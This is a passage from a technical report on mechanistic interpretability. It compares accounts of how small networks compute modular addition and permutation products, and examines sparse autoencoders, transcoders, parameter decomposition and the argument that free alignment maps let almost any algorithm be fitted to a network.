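In hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were nearly equal with either kind of attention. The researchers also examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one described as a clock and the other as a pizza. In both, two directions explained more than 99 percent of the variance in each circle the researchers plotted, as expected for a pizza. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

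This conclusion seems too strong. With ordinary attention, some neurons also had a term that depends on a + b, which is what multiplication would produce, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. They also found that gradient symmetricity differed between the two kinds of network. The difference was 0.78 on a statistical measure that is 0 for identical distributions, which they label "very strong", compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the first layer of neurons receives mostly the same information in both networks.

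### How both counts could be right

The claims that the two networks use different algorithms and that they use the same one can both be true if they describe the networks at different levels. But the coarser description must pass the test for causal abstraction on both networks.

Suppose the coarser algorithm records only where a + b falls on each circle. We run a network on 0 + 2 but replace its state on one circle with the state from 10 + 4. Both sums are 2 modulo 12, so the algorithm predicts that the replacement will change nothing. This prediction is correct for a clock. In a pizza, the midpoint moves to the center and the circle gives every answer a score of 0, so the algorithm does not describe the pizza.

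We can fix this by adding a variable for the strength of each circle. In the resulting algorithm, each circle contributes a wave that peaks at a + b, multiplied by the circle's strength, and the network adds the waves and chooses the answer with the highest score. The strength is always 1 in an ideal clock and |cos(w(a − b)/2)| in an ideal pizza. This algorithm describes both networks, and we can distinguish them with a finer description that specifies how each one sets the strength.

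The result also depends on which output we compare. On a pizza, the algorithm without strengths fails if we compare scores, but it may pass most tests if we compare only final answers, because other circles may hide the loss of strength. So the two counts can differ if one researcher compares answers and the other compares scores.

The single algorithm also has to be more specific than "add a and b modulo p", which is a trivial model of any network that does the task. The version with circles and strengths is more specific, because it excludes a network that memorized all the answers. The networks without clear circles are a harder test of this version. Some had points on looping curves, which combinations of waves can produce, but others had points along a line.

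These conditions don't resolve every disagreement, because some disagreements are about a single level, such as whether attention in a particular network multiplies the two points or only adds them. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that trained networks only add, the clock misdescribes how those networks combine their inputs, even if its formula fits their scores well.

### Three accounts of networks that combine permutations

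A similar dispute concerns networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. The network receives two of the 120 permutations of five objects and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) still uses this task, training on 40 percent of the 14,400 pairs and testing on the other 8,640. The permutations and the numbers modulo p are both groups, which are sets with a suitable rule for combining their members.

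Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks turn each permutation into a matrix, or grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices has the same effect as combining the permutations. Such an assignment is called a representation. To score a candidate answer c for the inputs a and b, the network multiplies the matrices for a and b, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c, and adds the numbers on the diagonal. In one important representation, this score is the number of objects that c and the right answer send to the same place, minus 1. For permutations of five objects, the right answer scores 4, and an answer one swap away scores 2.

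For numbers modulo p, the matrices are rotations of a circle, and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's. The clock is therefore a special case of the algorithm Chughtai and colleagues describe, but the pizza is not, because its scores also depend on a − b. In their main network, two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest did not change the network's error. Networks trained from different random seeds used different representations, so they concluded that general principles carry over between networks but particular circuits do not.

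Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) described a different algorithm for the same problem in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. In their account, a neuron responds to sets such as "all permutations that move object 2 to place 4". Its input is close to zero if the combined permutation belongs to the set. Otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of answers outside the set. Together, many neurons leave only one answer with the highest score.

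Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that these accounts described individual neurons correctly but did not fully explain how the neurons work together. We can see how their own circuit works by reducing it to three places. Give places 1, 2 and 3 the labels 0, 1 and 3. Apply permutation y first and x second. The circuit has nine neurons, one for each pair of a starting place and a final place. Each neuron does the following:

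1. Find where y sends the object at the starting place, and read the label there.
2. Find which place x sends to the final place, and read the label there.
3. Subtract the label in step 1 from the label in step 2, and replace a negative result with zero.

The neuron lowers the score of every answer that moves an object from its starting place to its final place. If the right answer makes that move, both labels belong to the same place, so the neuron's activation is zero and the right answer's score is not lowered. A wrong answer's score is always lowered, because it matches the three labels with each other in a different order, so at least one difference must be positive.

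Suppose y swaps places 1 and 2, and x swaps places 2 and 3. The table shows how much each possible answer loses.

| Answer | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1→3, 2→1, 3→2 (correct) | 0 |
| 1→1, 2→3, 3→2 | 1 |
| 1→2, 2→1, 3→3 | 2 |
| 1→1, 2→2, 3→3 | 3 |
| 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 | 3 |
| 1→3, 2→2, 3→1 | 3 |

Each of the earlier accounts describes part of this circuit. Each neuron uses only where y moves a particular object, so it does not distinguish between permutations that move that object to the same place, as Stander and colleagues found. The labels are also the positions, along one direction, of three points that the matrices of a representation shuffle among themselves, which agrees with Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights for one input have both of these properties exactly when they have the form their circuit requires.

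Their account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. With five objects, two representations use matrices of the same size, but a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for one and 100 for the other. Networks learn the first much more often.

### Scoring an explanation by a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by using each one to prove that a network is accurate. The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which applied it to small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. A verifier program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. This guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so a researcher cannot raise the minimum by claiming that the network is accurate.

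The simplest verifier runs the network on every input. It finds the exact accuracy and needs no explanation, but it is slow, and impractical for networks with very many possible inputs. A verifier that always returns 0 percent as a lower bound on accuracy is instant and correct, but it gives no information about the network. A good explanation should allow a verifier to be faster than the first and more informative than the second.

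The verifier first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and finds the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer. It then uses the weights to bound how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. Suppose the right answer scores 10 in the idealized network and the best wrong answer scores 7. If the differences could reduce this lead of 3 by at most 2, the real network must also be right, and the verifier counts the input. If they could reduce it by 4, the verifier does not count the input, even though the real network may be right. The idealized circuit for permutations treats all input pairs alike, so checking it takes a single run.

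Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects and tested each one.

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 percent, but it was close to 100 percent for about half of the networks and close to 0 for the rest. Many of the networks near 0 departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. In some, the labels differed between neurons, and in others, some neurons were missing. A missing neuron can make a wrong answer tie with the right one. In the small example, the second answer in the table loses a point only because of the neuron that goes from place 2 to place 3, and without that neuron it would tie with the right answer. The guarantee averaged 91.7 percent for the 55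 networks with neither fault.

All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier groups had described, so those properties alone could not show which networks the new explanation failed to fit. Interventions were also less decisive here. Stander and colleagues had used them to support the coset account, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network where that account could not hold, the results again appeared to support it.

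The score has two parts, the tightness of the guarantee and the length of the proof, and the length depends on the level of description. Running every input treats the network as only its weights, which gives a perfect guarantee but the longest proof. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) raises a similar objection to the work of Zhong and colleagues, whose description of part of one network came from listing every input and so compressed nothing. An explanation at a coarser level can shorten the proof, but the verifier still has to account for the difference between the idealized network and the real weights. The method therefore tests how well the two levels of description match, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats it as a measure of both accuracy and simplicity.

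The 0 percent score does not show that the coset account is false. The account does not specify, for example, how large a neuron's input should be when the combined permutation is outside its set, and the verifier has to assume the worst case for anything an explanation does not specify. A true but coarse explanation can therefore get the same score as a false one. Wu and colleagues regard a tight guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation but a loose one as only weak evidence against it, partly because a researcher has to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a proof.

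A tight guarantee is also limited, because it covers only the accuracy of the network's outputs. A short proof gives evidence about the network's steps, since a verifier that does not run every input has to rely on some structure in the weights. The method has worked on small networks, but *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies an obstacle to using it on larger ones. The parts of a trained network deviate from any neat explanation in ways that have no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case at each part, and these allowances add up until the guarantee is very weak.

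## Features, replacement models and weights as units of explanation

The explanations of modular addition used parts that a researcher could write down in advance, such as points on a circle or a matrix for each permutation. In a language model, nobody knows beforehand which parts to look for, so researchers train a second model to find them. Different methods divide up the activations, a layer's computation, or the weights, and each method can expose different mistakes.

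### Features and dictionary size

A sparse autoencoder divides up a list of activations, x, from one place in a network in two steps:

1. Compute the feature values f = σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets, and σ sets negative values to zero. A feature is active on an input if its value is above zero.
2. Compute the reconstruction x̂ = Df + d, where each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction in activation space and d is another list of offsets.

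Training adjusts all four to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(f) grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight in the loss. The researcher chooses λ and the number of features, called the dictionary size, before training.

The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary affects which features it finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. We can write its activations as six numbers, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle, so that a blue square is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). A dictionary with six features can give each color and each shape its own direction, so that a blue square activates two features. A dictionary with nine features can give each combination its own direction,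 so that a blue square activates only one.

Both dictionaries reproduce the activations exactly, so their squared error is 0. If S counts the active features, the penalty is 2λ for the six-feature dictionary and λ for the nine-feature one. Training therefore favors a "blue square" feature whenever the dictionary has room for it, regardless of how the network processes colors and shapes.

### Two tests for a definitive list

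Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature on it breaks down into others). They trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and also studied two public autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

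One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to add features to it from a larger dictionary. The reconstruction should improve if an added feature carries information that the small dictionary lacks, and get worse if the small dictionary already has that feature, because the same information is counted twice. For example, a second "blue" feature would turn a blue value of 1 into 2.

They sorted features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no counterpart with a similarity above 0.7 in the dictionary of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 percent, so it had been missing information. The error kept falling as dictionaries grew, from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, and the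 list of features did not look complete at any size.

One way to test whether features are atomic is to train an autoencoder on the feature directions of another autoencoder. In one experiment, this "meta" autoencoder had 2,304 features and rebuilt each of 49,152 directions from about four of them. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, words that start with a capital E, and a few others. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A language model that saw only descriptions of the pieces picked the original feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

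The evidence on atomicity is weaker than on completeness. The pieces explained only 55 percent of the variance in the original directions, so they may leave out much of a typical feature. But they closely resembled the features of ordinary autoencoders of similar size, which supports the idea that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones contain.

The list of features is fairly stable for a given dictionary size. When two dictionaries had the same number of features, 94 percent of the features in one had a counterpart in the other. The list varies mainly with dictionary size, which a researcher has to choose.

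### What "this feature is active" can match

The statement "the blue square feature is active" is either true or false of an autoencoder, because it means that a weighted sum is above zero. If the statement is about the network, it could mean that the activations contain the information "blue" and "square". This claim does not depend on the dictionary, since the six-feature dictionary leads to the same conclusion.

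It could also mean that the network uses blue squares as a unit. We can't tell from the activations alone, because that depends on later layers. Two networks could have the same activations here, but one might output 2 × blue + 3 × square, while the other passes the activations to a neuron that computes max(0, blue + square − 1).

| Input | Network that adds | Network with the combined neuron |
|---|---|---|
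| Red circle | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 2 | 0 |
| Red square | 3 | 0 |
| Blue square | 5 | 1 |

In the network that adds, changing red to blue raises the output by 2 for either shape, so "blue square" is only a name for a color and a shape that the network handles separately. In the other network, the same change has no effect on a circle but raises the output by 1 for a square, so the effect of color depends on shape. An autoencoder trained on these activations would find the same features for both networks. To distinguish the networks, a researcher has to change the color and the shape separately and record the outputs.

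Claims that a feature is inactive are even less reliable. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how a specific feature can take over part of a general one, leaving something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". If that feature is inactive, the text may still mention New York. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but they found none. Features tended to become less general as the dictionary grew.

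A claim about a feature can be faithful if it specifies the dictionary and predicts a testable effect. But the number of features counted in a network depends on the dictionary's settings. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### A layer that gives the right answer for the wrong reason

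An autoencoder reproduces activations but does not describe how the network computed them. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input, again using a few active features. This lets a researcher follow the effect of one feature on another without working through the neurons in between. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to study the circuit with which GPT-2 small compares numbers.

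The disadvantage is that a transcoder might produce a layer's output by a different method than the layer uses. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah (2025) argues that researchers underestimated the significance of moving from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder's features are a valid description of what the activations contain if they are understandable and account for those activations. A transcoder is used to describe the computation, and that description can be wrong even when the transcoder predicts the layer's output correctly.

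Olah's example is a layer that outputs the absolute value of each input. This takes two neurons per input, as the pizza method did for each absolute value. A transcoder trained on this layer normally finds exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one data point, with 1 for the first three inputs and 0 for the rest, so that it made up 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that responds to this data point and outputs a copy of it, although the original layer processes the point like any other.

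A version with two positive inputs, x1 and x2, shows how this can happen. The layer simply outputs (x1, x2), because both numbers are positive already. Suppose a transcoder has these features:

- d = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which adds its value to both outputs
- f1 = max(0, x1 − 2 × x2), which adds its value to the first output
- f2 = max(0, x2 − 2 × x1), which adds its value to the second output

| Input | Layer's output | d, f1, f2 | Transcoder's output |
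|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1 | 0.9, 1 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the training data consist of single nonzero inputs and many copies of (1, 1), this transcoder makes no errors. It also has a lower sparsity penalty than a faithful transcoder, because it needs only one active feature for (1, 1) instead of two. Olah found that whether such features form depends on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, so removing either prevents them.

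The two mechanisms respond differently to small changes. At (1, 1), raising x1 by 0.1 raises only the first output of the layer, but it raises both outputs of the transcoder. The Jacobian is a table of such effects, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Here it is

- (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the layer
- (1, 1) and (1, 1) for the transcoder.

Two entries differ by 1, so the sum of the squared differences is 2. When Olah penalized this sum during training, the false feature largely disappeared, although the remaining features were slightly off. He doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real networks, where neurons shared between features add small effects that an explanation should ignore. He calls the note very preliminary, and its example is deliberately artificial, so it shows that unfaithful transcoders are possible but not how common they are.

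### Replacement models and their checks

Ameisen and colleagues built the tracing method behind the earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later layer of neurons. Replacing the original model's neurons with this transcoder gives a more readable "replacement model".

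The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The researchers restricted the test to prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, to exclude easy ones.

Matching the original model on half of prompts is not enough to explain every prompt faithfully, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt they study. If the original layer outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 8, they add a constant of 2. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens, at their original values. The corrected model then matches every output on that prompt exactly. These changes guarantee the match, so it is no evidence that the mechanisms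 are the same. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a tangent, which touches a curve at one point and then moves away from it.

An attribution graph built from the corrected model shows how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output. Removing the less important ones typically leaves about a tenth of the features, and the graph then explains about 20 percent less of the behavior.

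To check the graphs, they intervened on the original network. In one test, they switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean both ranked the feature pairs in the same order.

A stricter test applied the same disturbance to both models and compared the results. One layer later, the changes in activations pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but agreement became much worse over further layers. The largest dictionaries reproduced the original activations better but were slightly less faithful on this test, so better reconstruction is not a reliable sign of a more faithful mechanism.

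Some of the checks are also easier to pass than they seem. The direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to appear in an experiment with fixed attention patterns, because the graph calculates that effect from the same weights. The experiment is more informative about indirect effects, where feature A changes B and B then changes C. In the case studies, the researchers usually chose the layer where an intervention had the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change the output.

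In the addition example, the graph predicted which path would fail but not which number would come out. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 from 95 to 98, as if the last digit had been computed from 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would have led to 92.

Cross-layer features carry a further risk because they can skip steps in the network's computation. Suppose layer 1 of a network computes u = max(0, x), layer 2 computes v = max(0, u), and the final output is u + v. For x = 2, the final output is 4. A cross-layer transcoder can produce the same result with a single feature that reads x and writes 2 to each layer's output. If we set u to 0 before layer 2 reads it, v and the final output both become 0 in the network. In the replacement model, the feature still writes 2 to layer 2's output because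 it reads x rather than u, so the final output is 2.

Ameisen and colleagues saw signs that a cross-layer transcoder can hide steps in a model's computation. For a prompt about capital cities, using an ordinary transcoder for each layer produced a graph with a chain of seven features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in layer 1, which made the graph easier to read but hid a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports the same kind of error in a small logical network whose true mechanism is known. The transcoders replaced multi-step circuits with sums of single-step circuits while still matching the network's behavior.

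Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it does not explain them. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It does not show the interesting step, which is that an attention head found "Sally" because it came after the earlier "Aunt". The graph is accurate, but it does not show the whole mechanism.

### Splitting the weights

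Parameter decomposition aims to avoid the need for a replacement model by taking apart the network's own weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) both look for components, each a set of weights for the network, that add up to the original weights. The second paper calls this condition "faithfulness". This report calls it the sum condition, because it doesn't establish that each component is a real step in the computation.

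Infinitely many decompositions satisfy the sum condition. Suppose a layer copies two inputs, x1 and x2, to two outputs. We can split its weights into one component that copies x1 and another that copies x2. We can also split them into one component that writes (x1 + x2)/2 to both outputs and another that writes (x1 − x2)/2 to the first output and (x2 − x1)/2 to the second.

| Input | Copy x1 | Copy x2 | Half the sum | Half the difference |
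|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, −2 |
| 4, 4 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

Both pairs of components add up to the same weights, and their outputs add up to the correct output. The methods look for the pair that lets the network use the fewest components on each input. If the inputs are always like (4, 0), with one number at zero, the methods choose the copying components, because one is enough. If the inputs are always like (4, 4) or (4, −4), the methods choose the other pair. The weights are the same either way, so the choice depends on the data as well.

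Even with this requirement, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* warns that the components could be unrelated to the network's real mechanisms. For example, suppose a single weight of 1 multiplies an input x, and a decomposition splits that weight into a component of 1 for texts about cats, another component of 1 for texts about dogs, and a remainder of −1. These add up to 1, and on a text about cats, the first component alone gives the right output, x. But the network has no separate weight for cats, so this distinction exists only in the decomposition.

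The remedy is to require that the unused components make no difference to the output. If we leave the dog component on for a text about cats, the output is 2x, and the decomposition fails this test. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* trains a function to estimate which components matter for each input, then checks whether the output stays the same when random mixtures of the others are left on. Bushnaq and colleagues made the test harder in 2026 by searching for the mixtures that change the output the most.

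They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. The decomposition had room for 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 remained in use and an average of 205 were needed for each token. The components and a remainder, which training keeps small, add up exactly to the original weights. The table gives the model's prediction error when only some components are switched on. The last column gives the percentage of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same error.

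| Components switched on | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones fully, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

The random mixtures were damaging but not disastrous. When the mixtures were chosen by deliberate search, the difference between the original and decomposed models' predictions grew with the length of the search. On a measure that is 0 when the predictions are identical, it was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is clearly not robust to 160 steps or more, and they argue that complete robustness might not be desirable. The components therefore match the network's mechanisms only partially under their strictest test.

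Their results on dictionary size are more encouraging. When they varied the number of available components from half to four times the original number, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. We would expect this if the stricter test prevents the splitting that Leask and colleagues studied. The components themselves may still change with dictionary size, but the number of active ones depends little on it.

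The components also need not match architectural units such as attention heads. Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behavior to a pair of components whose weights are spread across several heads. Removing the pair's contribution reduced attention to recent tokens across those heads. The certificates described earlier counted heads, so a mechanism like this would have counted as several units.

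### What a component means

In 2026, *Weights Read and Write Features* described what a component does in terms of activations. A component of the simplest kind, called rank one, is the product of two lists of numbers, u and v. It reads how far the activations x point in the direction v, and writes that amount in the direction u. The contribution is

g × (v · x) × u,

where g is a number that is above zero only when the component matters for that token. In the copying example, the "half the sum" component reads x1 + x2 and writes half of it to each output.

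This makes it easy to say what a component computes, but not what its directions mean. To interpret them, researchers again label each component by looking at examples of text on which it is active. Bushnaq and colleagues found components for coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and for the word "it". Their automatic labels missed that two components mostly respond just after the first token of a text. In some decompositions, components took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed with or against the direction v. A penalty on components that are active too often discouraged this, but Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that it is the best choice.

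So the weights are not quite as privileged as Bushnaq and colleagues' argument at the start of this report suggests. They determine what the components must add up to, but how to divide them depends on the inputs, on what counts as simple, and on how strictly the researcher tests the unused components. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) observes that activation-based methods give no canonical way to divide a model into a few reusable mechanisms, and presents the weights as a natural place to look for one. The case for the weights now rests on experiments like the one on dictionary size, which so far have used small models.

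### What each unit makes checkable

Each method produces units that have to match something in the network, and each match leaves room for a particular error.

| Unit | What has to match | Error that can pass | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder feature | Activations at one place | "Blue square" as a unit in a network that adds color and shape | Change the color and the shape separately |
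| Transcoder feature | A layer's output for each input | A feature for one repeated data point | Change the input slightly and compare both outputs |
| Weight component | The weights, after adding all components | Separate components for cats and dogs | Switch unused components back on |

The exact matches are the least informative results because they are guaranteed by construction. Components add up to the weights because a remainder is included, and a corrected replacement model gives the original output on its prompt because a constant is added. The tests in the last column are interventions whose results the researcher does not know beforehand. A unit can fail them even if it reproduces the network perfectly in ordinary use, so any claim that a unit is real has to specify the range of interventions it covers.

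## When any algorithm can be made to fit

A single rotation revealed the right algorithm in the small network with inputs p and q, and another made a failing description of the equality network pass. If researchers allow any reversible map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, not just rotations, they can match the network to any algorithm that gives the right answers, as long as the network meets a few conditions. Philosophers faced an earlier form of this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

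### Rocks that compute

In their triviality arguments, Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) concluded that loose mappings let almost any object carry out almost any computation. Imagine a lamp that switches itself on and off every minute, and a rock that warms in the sun from 20 degrees to 21, 22 and 23. If we label 20 and 22 degrees "on" and 21 and 23 degrees "off", the rock goes through the same states as the lamp. We can do this for any machine with a fixed sequence of states, so by this standard the rock carries out the computation of any such machine.

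The philosopher David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). He treated the state of a computation as a list of components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. Suppose the lamp also has a button, and the light changes only while someone holds the button down. The rock warms up regardless, so no part of it works like the button, and our labels no longer make it a lamp.

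Causal abstraction also requires the system to respond to interventions as the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that many people presumed such causal requirements would block the triviality arguments, but two circuits in their paper show why that is doubtful.

### Two circuits and a relabeling

Both circuits solve the pairs task. One is the two-comparison algorithm. The other, which we can call the shortcut circuit, makes the first comparison but never uses the result.

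| Circuit | Internal variables | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two comparisons | B1 is 1 if the first pair matches, B2 is 1 if the second pair matches | Yes if B1 equals B2 |
| Shortcut | D1 is 1 if the first pair matches, D2 is the final answer, worked out in one step from all four inputs | Whatever D2 is |

Changing B1 changes the first circuit's answer, but changing D1 never changes the second circuit's answer, because no other part of that circuit uses D1. By the ordinary test, the two circuits implement different algorithms.

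We can define a new variable in the shortcut circuit that is 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. If the first pair matches, the final answer is yes exactly when the second pair matches. If the first pair differs, the final answer is yes exactly when the second pair differs too. In both cases, D1 equals D2 exactly when the second pair matches, so the new variable is B2. We can also relabel D1 as B1. The table shows what happens when we set B1 to 0 and leave B2 unchanged.

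| Inputs | Before: D1, D2 | Relabeled: B1, B2 | After setting B1 to 0 | Converted back: D1, D2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | yes becomes no |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no becomes yes |

The two-comparison algorithm predicts these answers. The relabeling is reversible, so we can also turn the two-comparison circuit into the shortcut circuit. Anyone who allows free relabeling therefore has to say that each circuit implements both algorithms.

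The match depends on the conversion back, where we compare B1 with B2 to find the new D2. The shortcut circuit itself lacks this step. In the circuit's own terms, the intervention fixes D1 at 0 and gives D2 a new rule, under which it ignores the first pair and is 1 if the second pair differs. The two models agree perfectly under matching interventions, but this agreement does not tell us where in the circuit B2 is represented, and here no separate part of the circuit holds it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact transformations in general leave this question open.

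### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen with almost any network. They made five assumptions:

1. We could list all possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and for digital images, but not for networks that accept arbitrary real numbers.
2. Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
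3. From every layer, the network can reach every possible answer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network choose it.
4. The algorithm fits inside the network. Each of its variables can have a neuron to itself, in an order that respects the layers, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the same task has an alignment map with which it correctly predicts the result of every interchange intervention.

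The network that answers yes only if p and q are both 1 shows how the proof works. It has two hidden units, h1 and h2, with different values for each of its four inputs, and it answers yes if they add up to more than 1.8. Consider an odd algorithm for this task. It first works out V, which is 1 if p and q differ, and then answers yes if p is 1 and V is 0. We can fit it to the network with a code book:

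1. Give each of the four activation states a pair of equal numbers. The state for p = 0, q = 0 becomes (1, 1), the state for 0, 1 becomes (2, 2), the state for 1, 0 becomes (3, 3) and the state for 1, 1 becomes (4, 4). Either number alone identifies the input, so we can say that the first number holds V.
2. To swap V, take the first number from the donor and the second from the base. With the base 1, 0 and the donor 0, 0, this gives (1, 3), which is not the code of any input.
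3. Work out what the algorithm predicts. The 1 means that V is 0, and the 3 means that p is 1, so the answer should be yes.
4. Choose activations that no input produces and that make the network answer yes, such as h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, and let (1, 3) stand for them.

There are 12 mixed codes like (1, 3), of which 3 need a yes and 9 need a no. Once we fill them all in, the algorithm predicts every swap correctly, although the network has no unit for V and never uses it. The network only has to tell its inputs apart, answer them correctly and be able to produce both answers, because everything else the algorithm needs is in the code book.

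The general proof follows the same steps with infinitely many inputs. No list can include every real number, so there is always an unused number for each state and an unused set of activations for each mixed code. Sutter and colleagues then repeat the construction layer by layer, using the spare neuron in each layer to carry a record of the earlier variables.

The paper gives some evidence that the second assumption is realistic. It proves that language models with random weights satisfy the assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. For a small trained network, a search through ten samples of 1,280,000 inputs each found no two inputs with the same activations. The equality network that we checked by hand violates the assumption, because the pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 both leave h1 and h2 at zero. The theorem can therefore fail when a layer discards information. In this network, the first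 object can't be recovered from h1 and h2, so no alignment map for that layer can fit an algorithm that stores it.

### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but a researcher might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of alignment map and measured the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on swaps held out from training. An identity map leaves the activations as they are and matches variables to groups of neurons. A linear map rotates the activations, as distributed alignment search does. A non-linear map passes them through a reversible neural network, which can be small or large.

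The first experiment used the pairs task and a network with three layers of 16 units that was right more than 99 percent of the time. With linear maps, the IIA of the two-comparison algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, which seems to show where the network stores its comparisons. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared and the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80 percent on an untrained network with random weights.

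The algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and then works out the answer in a single step stayed near 50 percent, the level of chance, with every map. Results on the swaps used for training help explain why. The non-linear map could reach more than 99 percent on 1,000 of them but no more than 55 percent on 1,280,000, so it could memorize a small set but not a large one. The network had also compressed the relevant information into very small differences. In its first layer, the closest inputs with the same two comparison results were about 20 times closer together than the closest inputs with different results. Among the raw inputs, that ratio was only about 2.

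So in practice even a flexible map can fail to fit an algorithm whose variables the network has nearly discarded. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the maps in these experiments as strikingly difficult to find, but that is true only of this algorithm, and the two-comparison algorithm was easy to fit.

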